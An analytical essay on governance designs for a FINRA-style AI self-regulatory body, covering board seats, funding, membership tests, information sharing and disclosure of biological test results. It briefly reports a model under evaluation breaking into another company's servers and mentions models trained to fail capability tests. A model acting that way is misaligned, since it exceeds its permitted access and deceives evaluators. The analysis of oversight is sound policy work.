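Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a FINRA-style standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source AI community, presumably alongside people from the AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Kahn doesn't say how many seats each group would get. The numbers matter because three outsiders, for example, could argue with six company representatives but not outvote them. The open-source representatives might also work for companies with products to protect, so they could be independent of the largest developers and still have a commercial interest in the body's decisions.

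*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a board on which independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three seats. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas considers the board the strongest protection against partisan control of AI rules, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

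He also wanted the companies to elect the industry governors instead of getting a seat each. He expects this to make it harder for a single company to push through rules that favor it. Elections would also keep the board small enough to work. The effect would depend on the election rules. If the six FMF members elected four governors and filled each seat by majority vote, any four companies voting together could take all the seats, so Amazon, Google and Anthropic would need only one ally. Under a proportional system, smaller groups could win seats too.

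Under Thomas's procedure, a nominating committee with an independent majority would put forward candidates for independent governor. Each candidate would then need the approval of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, and the government agency supervising the body could veto the result. The first independent governors would have no predecessors to approve them, so Congress would have to name them in the law or set up a special selection committee.

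The double majority is meant to produce governors whom the companies respect, but it also lets the companies reject people they fear. On a board with six industry governors, three could deny any candidate a majority of the industry votes. They wouldn't need to propose someone weaker, because if two of the eight independent seats stayed empty, the independent governors would no longer outnumber the industry governors. A rule that let the supervisor fill a seat after several months of deadlock would reduce the temptation to hold out.

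Thomas would have technical staff draft the rules and separate enforcement staff carry out tests and audits. The board would approve rules and settle disputes, so he thinks its members need judgment and experience of adversarial oversight more than scientific distinction. He would look for someone closer to an activist investor than to the Turing Award winners he says Hassabis envisions. That seems right, because the board must notice when expert staff, some of them on loan from the companies, have written a rule too leniently. A few board members would still have to understand the tests well enough to explain them to the others.

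### Why FINRA has public governors

Both proposals take FINRA's board as a model, and much of that board's present form is the result of a scandal. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), regulated brokers and also ran the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers called market makers offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, and they made money from the difference, known as the spread.

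The SEC's press release on the case (1996) described how market makers quoted many shares only in even eighths of a dollar, or steps of 25 cents, which kept the quoted spread on those shares at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at the quoted prices lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Market makers treated the convention as a professional norm and sometimes enforced it through intimidation.

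The NASD had known about the practice since at least 1990 but failed to investigate it properly. The SEC (1996) also found that the NASD had done too little to make market makers trade at the prices they quoted and report their trades on time. It attributed these failures partly to the "undue influence" that market makers, who profited from wide spreads, had over the NASD's regulation of them.

The NASD settled the case without admitting or denying the misconduct. Instead of paying a fine, it agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better supervision. It also had to give independent public and non-industry members at least half the seats on its board, on the boards of subsidiaries with regulatory duties, and on several important committees, including the nominating committee.

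"Non-industry" is a broader category than "public". It could include an executive of a company whose shares traded on Nasdaq, who did not work for a broker but had a business interest in the market. In July 1996, the SEC (1996) approved by-law changes for 120 days. The changes followed a plan for a board of nine to 13 governors, of whom a majority had to be non-industry but only two had to be public.

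The NASD (1996) said in its reply to the SEC's report that its board already had a non-industry majority and that its subsidiaries' boards and main policy committees were half non-industry. If so, the order did not change the balance of seats much, but it did take away the NASD's freedom to change it back.

As well as addressing board seats, the SEC ordered the NASD to give its regulatory staff sole discretion over what to investigate and prosecute, and to keep its district and market surveillance committees out of decisions about whether to bring a case. Professional hearing officers, all lawyers, would preside over disciplinary hearings, and a new internal audit staff would report to a committee with a public and non-industry majority. The staff rules mattered at least as much as the board seats, because even a very independent board can't act on a problem nobody brings to it.

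An outside auditor soon criticized the NASD for classifying people who sat on the boards of brokerage firms as public, even though the SEC had said in 1997 that they should be classified as industry. FINRA now requires its public governors to have no material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organization. PIABA, a group of lawyers who represent investors, argued in its *FINRA Governance Review* that FINRA protects investors less well if its public governors are not independent enough.

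An AI forum would probably find independence even harder to define. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and still own its shares, or run a university laboratory that depends on a developer for grants or free computing. A strict definition would rule many of them out, and a loose one would give seats intended to restrain the companies to people who would vote with them.

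### FINRA's request for an industry majority

FINRA's board has 10 industry governors. Seven of those seats are reserved for firms of particular sizes, including three for small firms, so the largest brokers cannot fill them all (FINRA's *Election Notice*, 2026). The board also has a seat for the chief executive and 12 public governors, according to a FINRA announcement, though FINRA's board page lists 11 public governors. If passing a rule takes a majority of all seats, 12 public governors could pass one alone if they all agreed, but 11 would need one more vote.

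In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public governors on its board, reversing the current balance. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA filed the proposal on November 2 and the SEC published notice of it on November 10. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive, with one or two more industry governors than public governors. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six. Industry governors could also have a majority on the executive, finance, nominations and regulatory policy committees, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA is separately asking the SEC to release it from the 1996 undertaking on board and committee seats.

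This is how the boards compare if every seat has one vote and a rule needs a majority of all seats:

| Board | Industry seats | Outside seats | Chief executive | Votes needed | Who can pass a rule without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Any four companies |
| FMF with eight independents | 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Independents, if all eight agree |
| FMF with nine independents | 6 | 9 | 0 | 8 | Any eight of the independents |
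| FINRA with 12 public governors | 10 | 12 | 1 | 12 | Public governors, if all 12 agree |
| FINRA's proposal, smallest board | 7 | 5 | 1 | 7 | Industry governors, if all seven agree |
| FINRA's proposal, largest board | 10 | 9 | 1 | 11 | Neither side, but industry needs only the chief executive |

FINRA mainly argues that the circumstances of 1996 no longer exist. The NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, so the regulator no longer owns a market whose dealers it has to police. FINRA also points to its professional enforcement staff, its independent hearings and the SEC's oversight. It expects the change to make better use of industry expertise and to bring in firms of more varied sizes and business models.

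Giving up Nasdaq removed one conflict of interest. But the SEC also complained in 1996 that regulated firms had too much influence over their regulator, and FINRA still regulates the firms that would get the majority. FINRA's board appoints the public governors from candidates put forward by the nominating committee. If this procedure stays, industry governors could control both the nominations and the appointments, and so choose the people who are supposed to keep them in check.

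Even if FINRA had an industry majority, the SEC would still oversee it. SAFA reportedly would have no government overseer, so if it had an industry majority, nobody outside the companies could overrule it.

### What the FMF can afford

The FMF's annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million for 2025. If members' fees made up all of the 2025 revenue and every company paid the same, each paid $500,000.

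Programs' share of spending rose from 55% to 61% between the two years, while administration's share fell from 42% to 35%. Development, which usually means raising money and building relationships, rose from 3% to 4%. A new organization has to pay for lawyers, accounting and an office before it produces much, so the high share for administration in 2024 is not especially worrying. If the forum spent about as much as it received, its spending on programs grew from $1.1 million to roughly $1.8 million.

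At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic alone takes in $3 million of revenue in about 23 minutes. The forum may still have enough money for its work, because member companies' experts can write guidance and attend meetings while their employers pay them, and none of that labor has to appear in the FMF's accounts.

The FMF's budget is too small for it to test models itself. Thomas puts the yearly pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million, so the FMF's entire 2025 revenue would cover the pay of three, with nothing left for computing power, an office or an executive director. A forum with this budget depends on its members to run the tests and report what they find. A body that checks the companies' results needs its own staff, and therefore a budget many times larger.

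### The AI Safety Fund

The $12 million AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023, is four times as large as the forum's operating revenue for 2025. The founding companies' partners in the fund include the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The annual report does not break down the $12 million between companies and philanthropies.

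The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000, for work on biological safety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behavior by AI. In November 2025, a second round gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000, for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, but Meserole wrote in the annual report's opening letter that more than $10 million had been allocated. The report does not explain the difference.

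The grants have produced tests that people outside the companies can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments. Many of the questions are based on original micrographs and photographs. Regulators, academic researchers and the developers' safety teams can all use the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. When the annual report came out, a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous was still pending.

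The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The FMF then took over and awarded the second round itself. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects that remove urgent obstacles to progress in safety and security.

The change was a practical response to Meridian's closure, but it removed a useful barrier. Some of the fund's grantees design tests for models that the FMF's members sell. A researcher whose test makes those models look dangerous may now have to ask the members' own association for the next grant. Nothing in the annual report suggests that the FMF has punished anyone for an unwelcome result, and the virology test it funded does not flatter its members. Researchers might still avoid subjects that could put their funding at risk, even if nobody asks them to. Giving grant decisions to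 a panel with no company employees would mostly solve this, at little cost.

### Fees or a levy on computing

Under Hassabis's plan the leading AI laboratories would pay, as the FMF's members do. A few companies can agree on fees quickly, without waiting for Congress, and taxpayers don't have to pay. But a body that depends on a few companies for its income has to consider the risk of one leaving, even if none openly threatens to. If the FMF's six members pay equal fees, losing one would cost it a sixth of its fee income. If larger companies pay more, losing one of them could cost it much more.

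Compulsory fees stop a member from withdrawing its funding, but they may not remove the suspicion of favoritism. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting the brokerage firms that fund it ahead of individual investors.

Thomas instead proposes charging companies that provide computing power. They would pass the cost on to their customers, so foreign developers and people running freely downloadable models would also contribute whenever they used American data centers. No single developer would contribute enough to have much influence over the body. The body would set its own budget, subject to its government supervisor's approval, and the law would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge as a percentage of spending on computing.

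Even a 0.1% charge on the $70 billion in commitments that Anthropic has to meet within 12 months would raise $70 million. That is more than 23 times the FMF's 2025 revenue and enough to pay 70 engineers at Thomas's rate.

The charge would have its own problems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power as well as AI models, so they would pay much of it and have a strong interest in the rate. Developers with their own data centers could avoid a charge on sales unless it also applied to the computing they used themselves. Depending on how Congress defined computing, a hospital or a weather service might also have to pay for the supervision of frontier models. The legal minimum matters most in the long run, because without one the companies could lobby to cut the body's funding once public attention had moved on.

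Fines are a poor source of money to depend on. A body that paid its staff out of fines would need members to keep breaking the rules, and would have a reason to pursue violations that were easy to prove rather than those that were dangerous. FINRA keeps fines separate from its operating budget, and its board votes separately on how to use them (FINRA, 2026).

SAFA can't really choose a levy yet, because a private body can't impose a charge on companies that haven't agreed to pay it. A levy like Thomas's needs a law. In the meantime, founding members could pay several years' fees in advance, with no refund for leaving early. They would still choose the amount themselves, but a company that disliked a ruling couldn't take its money back.

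## Who may join and who sets the entry test

The FMF already asks each new member to commit money for several years. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in 2025, an applicant has to satisfy the forum on three points:

- Capability: it must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale.
- Safety record: it must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and that it supports third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
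- Contribution: it must take part in the forum's workshops and activities, and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

A cloud company that mainly runs other developers' models could qualify, because deploying models at scale is enough. The safety requirements mostly concern documents and procedures. A company can pass even if its reviews have never delayed a model, as long as they could in principle. Applicants must also acknowledge risks to society that the forum's own work mostly leaves out.

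The membership page gives an email address for inquiries but doesn't identify who judges applications. It also doesn't mention publishing refusals or expelling members. The operating board is the obvious candidate for judge, and its six directors all work for member companies. An association's bylaws usually settle these matters. The forum would normally have attached its bylaws to its application for tax exemption, which it must show to anyone who asks. Unless the bylaws provide otherwise, outsiders might never learn that the forum had turned a company down.

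### How far behind a member can be

As the Frontier Model Forum defines the frontier, an applicant's model only has to beat those already in wide use for at least 12 months. Suppose that the leading developer releases a better model every three months, with these illustrative scores on a broad set of tests:

| Leader's release | Score | Deployed for 12 months by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 60 | Yes |
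| March 2026 | 66 | No |
| June 2026 | 72 | No |
| September 2026 | 78 | No |
| December 2026 | 85 | No |

In December 2026 an applicant's model has to score more than 60. A developer six months behind the leader has a model that scores 72, so it passes. A developer 12 months behind has a model that scores 60, so it fails. In June 2027 the threshold would rise to 72, and the first developer's model would no longer qualify if it had released nothing new. The company might still keep its membership, because the capability criterion concerns its expertise and resources, not its latest model.

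Only widely deployed models raise the standard for entry, so a model that a laboratory does not release, or withdraws after nine months, has no effect on it.

If a developer six months behind isn't a member, then either it or the forum must have some other reason for keeping it out. xAI is the most interesting case. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published safety policies. Six are the FMF's members. The others are xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. xAI has also agreed to government testing, which should count as support for third-party evaluation. If its models are less than a year behind the leaders, it appears to meet much of the test. It may not have applied. Its owner, Elon Musk, sued OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI would presumably have a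 say in admitting it.

Mistral, a French developer, is not on METR's list. Even if it is close enough to the frontier, it could fail the entry test on its safety record, unless it has published a suitable policy since METR compiled the list.

As far as the public record shows, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were all still outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in December 2026. The FMF's criteria don't exclude foreign companies or developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Several Chinese developers release such models, and so did Meta when it joined in 2024. But a Chinese member would have access to a confidential channel where American companies discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the US government would probably object.

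### Entry tests for a body with binding rules

A voluntary forum can use a loose definition of who may join because a company that disagrees with it can leave, but a body with binding rules needs a test it can apply to companies that don't want to be members.

Computation is the easiest entry criterion to measure. Thomas would begin with every company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. He says only a handful of models on the market reach that threshold. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days and the EU's threshold of 10^25 in just under three days.

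This test covers anyone who trains on a huge scale, even if the resulting model is mediocre. It misses developers who get strong results from less computation, such as by training a small model on a larger one's answers. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. That is a ninth of the threshold, but the model would be just as dangerous. A company can also stop training just below the threshold, or divide the work among affiliates and count each part separately. Thomas would let the supervising agency designate companies that had plainly arranged their affairs to avoid the rules.

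Financial tests measure the company instead of the model. Thomas notes that Anthropic proposed a combination of financial triggers in its 2026 framework. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, combines a revenue test with a computation test. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations faces the law's fuller duties only if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

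A revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions and has nothing to sell yet. A spending test would cover that laboratory, unless a partner paid for its computing. A rule that requires both heavy computation and high revenue exempts any company that falls short on either.

The most direct test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone attack a power grid, regardless of what the model cost. But someone has to test the model to find out whether its developer belongs in the body. The developer can make the model look weaker by testing it without the tools customers use, or by training it to fail certain questions.

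Capability tests are also prone to vague wording. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose developers don't release the parameters) with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with a briefing on the framework said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A company could argue that such terms don't apply to it, and an official could stretch them to cover a company that had fallen out of favor.

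*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would replace such phrases with a scale of hazard levels, like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Government agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would also test the scale against real incidents.

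Thomas would use the computation threshold first and eventually replace it with a capability test. That order seems sensible because a company can calculate the number of training operations in advance, whereas experts still have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them.

### Why members shouldn't draw the line

The companies already inside a binding body gain or lose depending on where the entry threshold is set. A low threshold makes smaller rivals share the cost of the rules, while a high one keeps the votes among a few large companies. Members gain most if their rivals have to follow the rules but have no say in writing them.

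For this reason, Thomas would make the supervising agency responsible for the entry threshold and let the self-regulatory body only advise on it. He also wants a threshold that admits startups developing new models, so that someone represents their interests.

His own plan would still require foreign developers to comply with the rules without letting them join or vote. He argues that foreign nationals couldn't get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for models used in the United States. Foreign companies already list their shares on American stock exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

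Under the plan, cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only after the body had certified that version for the US market. Foreign open-weight models are harder to control because their developers have no particular reason to cooperate, so Thomas would put the duty on the American businesses that deploy them. The supervising agency could keep a register of approved models, tested at public expense. Businesses would have to attest that they had not weakened a model's safeguards. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could get around these rules, but thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

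Companies that deploy open-weight models would answer to the agency, not to the self-regulatory body, so developers of closed models would not write the rules for their open-weight competitors. SAFA, as currently planned, lacks this protection because no agency would supervise it. 李 reports that SAFA would write the standards and benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. Its founders could still ask CAISI, the government's testing center, to set the threshold, even if CAISI had no other power over them.

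Decisions on individual applicants raise a similar problem. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) helps technology companies keep terrorist material off their platforms. According to the newsletter article *Inside the Decline of GIFCT*, by The Final Boss, the forum denied TikTok access to its shared database, although TikTok had completed the required training and addressed concerns about its ties to China. Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and X led the forum, and three of the four competed with TikTok for viewers. A single newsletter article is weak evidence, and the companies may have had genuine security concerns. But if the account is right, TikTok's users lost some protection from terrorist material because of a decision in which its competitors had a stake.

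### The quarrel over SAFA's scope

Meta has opposed a strong regulator since before SAFA was named. In the week of August 17, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised concerns about a national regulator in a call with President Trump. By early September, the White House was considering two models. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as a FINRA-style body funded by the companies it would oversee and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one for films.

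Reports differ on what Zuckerberg wanted from Trump's plan for an AI regulator. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Hadas Gold, 2026) reports that he advised Trump against the idea. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), citing a senior White House official, reports that Trump called Zuckerberg, who did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the regulator's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach. A regulator staffed that way might have done little to constrain Meta.

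Zuckerberg then came up with an alternative. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the September accord to a conversation he had at a state dinner. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg circulated the draft and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The one-page accord asks for four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it.

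Zuckerberg called the accord something "the whole industry could come to". A text that demands so little should attract more companies than SAFA, but it restrains them less. Meta had also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, saying that it went beyond the EU's AI Act, according to the newsletter AI News. The Act still applied to Meta. No comparable federal law backs SAFA's standards, so none would bind Meta if it stayed out of SAFA.

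The first round of evaluations will probably skip many open-weight developers, but 李 reports that they could come under SAFA's standards later if their models reach the threshold. The planners haven't settled who can be a member or take part. An open-weight developer could therefore face pressure to follow standards that three of its competitors wrote before it was a member.

The industry had already begun to divide along these lines in July. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reported that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. The letter appeared while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. Days later, more than 30 companies joined an Nvidia-led security alliance. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, noted that none of SAFA's three planners was among them.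 The open-weight side has commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if more companies run their own models.

Being left out also has advantages. Fortune's sources say that the government's review framework appears to omit open-weight models, and some observers think this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. So open-weight developers may want a vote on SAFA's standards but be happy to avoid its tests. The public has reason to want at least the most capable open-weight models tested, because developers can't recall them once they are released.

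### Whether the rules would keep newcomers out

Thomas's reply to fears about a barrier to entry, that compliance costs little compared with frontier training, is true only if the threshold is high enough. If the chips in the earlier example rent for $2 an hour each, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Hiring 20 engineers to deal with the rules, at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year each, adds about 14% to that. They would be a much smaller share of the company's total spending, which also includes experiments, other staff and failed attempts. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million, less than the same 20 engineers.

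Cheaper chips weaken the reply further. They lower the cost of reaching a fixed threshold but not the salaries of compliance staff, so the rules gradually apply to companies that can less easily afford to comply. A binding body could raise the threshold over time or give smaller developers lighter duties. Neither measure would help open-weight developers meet a duty to withdraw released models.

### When admission is too easy

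A forum that admits everyone can give a careless company a good reputation. Suppose that six of ten developers are careful and four are careless. If all ten join, a customer who picks a member at random has a 60% chance of getting a careful one, the same as if the forum didn't exist. If an entry test excludes three of the careless companies and none of the careful ones, the chance rises to 86%.

The FMF has some financial reason to be lenient, because each new member brings at least three years of funding. But it still has only six members, so it has hardly been recruiting companies for their fees. The greater weakness is that a company could pass much of the published safety test with well-written documents. In other industries, poor performers have sometimes been keen to join voluntary schemes, and they would find such a test easier to pass than one based on results.

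A new organization can also improve the reputation of a whole industry. 李 cites a person involved in the FMF's work who doubted that bodies like SAFA would necessarily solve the problems of governing AI. That person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

Strict admission also has the drawback of excluding careless developers, who may most need warnings about dangerous flaws. A forum could send warnings to any developer that can be trusted to keep them secret, but let only companies that pass a tougher test every year advertise their membership.

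GIFCT offers some ideas for admitting smaller companies. It charges dues by membership tier and runs a program that helps members keep meeting its published criteria, for example by revising their policies on extremist content. By December 2025 it had grown from a few founders to more than 35 companies, and its members had elected Discord and Twitch to its operating board (GIFCT, 2025). GIFCT's members didn't have to build anything as expensive as a frontier model to qualify, so the FMF could not expect to grow as much.

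### Seats for civil society

Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the industry, who have neither seats nor votes on the FMF's operating board. GIFCT gives outsiders a modest role through an advisory committee with a civil-society majority and a minority from governments and international bodies. According to GIFCT's *Who We Are*, the committee's chair sits on the operating board without a vote. The chair can object to a decision before the companies make it, which FMF outsiders cannot do. But the company-run board reviews the committee's membership, so the companies have some control over who advises them.

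Giving outsiders votes would increase their power, but it is unclear whom they represent. No civil-society group speaks for the whole public, some depend on donations from people who invest in AI, and few have the staff to judge a technical standard. These are good reasons not to let them decide how to test a model for biological risks.

The reasons for excluding groups from outside the industry are weaker for decisions on membership. Judging whether a company has met a published criterion takes less technical knowledge than writing the criterion, and existing members' conflict of interest is greatest when they judge who meets it. A small panel with a majority from outside the industry could decide on admissions and expulsions, with help from technical advisers, and publish its reasons. Its members would need to have no financial ties to the applicant or its competitors.

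## What members tell each other and what the public is told

People outside the FMF have no say in its decisions, so they depend on what it chooses to publish. It publishes a good deal of guidance but very little about the confidential channel its members use to warn each other of dangers.

### The 2025 agreement

On March 28, 2025, the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what the agreement covers:

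- Vulnerabilities: flaws that make a model less safe or secure. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.
- Threats: attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorized access to it, and information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or attack computer systems.

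The forum and its members' lawyers spent about a year defining this scope and arranging legal protections. They kept the scope narrow and focused on national security and public safety, so a flaw that makes a chatbot rude to customers presumably wouldn't qualify.

The forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that every member belongs to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). So a company that discovers a dangerous flaw may warn the others, but nothing the forum has published suggests that it must.

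The forum has described only part of how its members share information. Before the agreement, it ran some trial briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people who misused its models, the forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Under the agreement, a company shares information with the relevant teams at other companies through the forum's secure system.

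Those teams may use the information only for safety and security, not to make their own company's products more capable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, and creating training data to fix a known safety gap.

That limit is hard to enforce because people can't forget what they have read. If one company warns the others that its new model can break into well-defended networks, they also learn how far ahead the company is. Information about capabilities of concern is therefore probably the hardest to share, although it may also matter most to everyone else.

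The forum hasn't said how quickly a company should pass on a warning, whether it can leave out a particular rival, or whether a company that never contributes still receives everyone else's warnings. Suppose a warning costs a company $50,000 in staff and lawyers' time to prepare, and saves each of the other five $30,000. If all six companies send one warning, each spends $50,000 and saves $150,000. But a company that sends nothing still saves $150,000 and spends nothing. Voluntary sharing can still work if the people involved know each other and notice who never contributes, but it would be easier to trust if outsiders could see that all six companies contributed.

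### The first year's results

In its *Progress Update* of February 16, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

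The forum's account gave no numbers and no examples of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. An outsider can't tell whether the members exchanged five warnings or 500, or whether most came from a single company. Some useful sharing very likely took place, since security staff at rival companies face many of the same attackers, but the account would be just as accurate if there had been only a little.

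The channel has also reached fewer organizations than the forum's founders intended. They asked the forum to set up ways of sharing information among companies, governments and other interested parties, but in May 2026 only the six member companies were using the channel. The forum planned to try it with other frontier developers and was exploring what it could share with governments. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that no startups or smaller companies belong to the forum, so a small developer whose model has the same flaw as a member's may never hear about it.

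Officials were poorly informed too. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws by itself, Meserole told the subcommittee that policymakers had known relatively little about where these abilities were heading. He argued the trend had been visible for nearly two years. By then the companies had been able to discuss such capabilities through a private channel for more than a year. Some also had separate voluntary arrangements with CAISI, the government's testing center, but evidently these hadn't kept policymakers well informed either.

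Anthropic did alert the government and some large companies before making Mythos widely available. Representative Seth Magaziner praised it for this at the same hearing, but objected that everyone was "just crossing our fingers" that the next developer would do the same (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

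### When something goes wrong

In its May 2026 brief, the forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually required by law, telling an authority that something has already gone wrong. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it, and the developer's own staff do most of this work.

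It is useful to distinguish sharing information with other companies from reporting it to a regulator, because the two need different rules. A company might tell its rivals about a suspicious pattern before it knows whether anything serious has happened. If it had to report the same suspicion to a regulator, it would probably wait for more evidence or keep quiet. Regulators might also receive so many minor reports that they miss an important one.

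None of these activities necessarily involves telling the public anything, though. In a case like the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, where a model under evaluation broke into another company's servers, incident response means the two companies stop the intrusion and repair the damage. Through information sharing, other developers might learn how the model got out. Incident reporting would inform an authority if the event met the legal definition. Everyone else would find out only if one of the companies, the authority or a journalist decided to tell them. The forum's table comparing the three activities doesn't list the public as a participant in any of them.

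At the June hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez asked Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who would be responsible if an AI system wrongly shut down a city's water supply. He said he didn't know, and asked how the public would even find out. He expected people would have to rely on the city to tell them, because the companies would not be forthcoming.

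State law fills part of this gap. Ramirez noted that New York and California already require frontier developers to report safety incidents. Under California's law, the reports go to the state's emergency services office, so the public depends on what that office releases.

The forum also advised lawmakers not to design sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report, arguing that companies would then share less. This is a reasonable concern, but an exception for shared information could easily become too wide. A company shouldn't be able to avoid reporting a serious incident by discussing it in a confidential channel first. Lawmakers can prevent this by tying the duty to the incident itself. If a model breaks into someone's servers, its developer then has to report the break-in whether or not it has told its competitors, and sharing a suspicion creates no new duty.

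The forum also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. A law could require a short notice within days and a full explanation later, so the authority wouldn't have to wait for the company to finish its investigation.

### What to publish about biological tests

Some information is dangerous to publish, and people in the field call this an information hazard. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped someone with a biological weapon could help the next person who tried. They also worry about attention hazards, where a report gives someone a harmful idea without explaining how to carry it out. The Frontier Model Forum promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that domain experts will review material on biological threats before the forum publishes it.

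In March 2025 the forum proposed a way to decide who should see what. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biological safety test into three tiers:

| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, who took part, which models were tested, sample tasks, main findings and the study's limitations |
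| Trusted experts, including other developers and government agencies | Detailed threat scenarios, full methods, detailed interpretation of results, and how testers enhanced the model's abilities |
| Only those responsible for the model's safety | Specific ways to exploit the model, training data and private test data |

The public tier contains 11 of the 18 types of information on the forum's list. If the results are worrying enough, companies may withhold four of the 11: the models tested, the sample tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings. These four make up much of what an outsider would need to judge how dangerous a model is.

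The forum noted that some experts want more openness when a company claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a claim is a reason to let people use the model, so others should be able to check it. If the model does have the ability, a company might publish little more than an overall risk level. That makes sense as a precaution against attackers, but it means the public may get the shortest explanation for the most dangerous models, when it most needs to know whether the safeguards are good enough.

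The experts also disagreed about whether to publish how testers had enhanced a model, for example by giving it extra tools or training. These details affect how reassuring a result is, because testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model after two hours provide much weaker evidence of safety than testers who fail after 200. Many experts wanted to make the details public, but the forum put them in the middle tier because there was "not sufficient consensus". It suggested that companies could publish the number of hours without revealing the methods.

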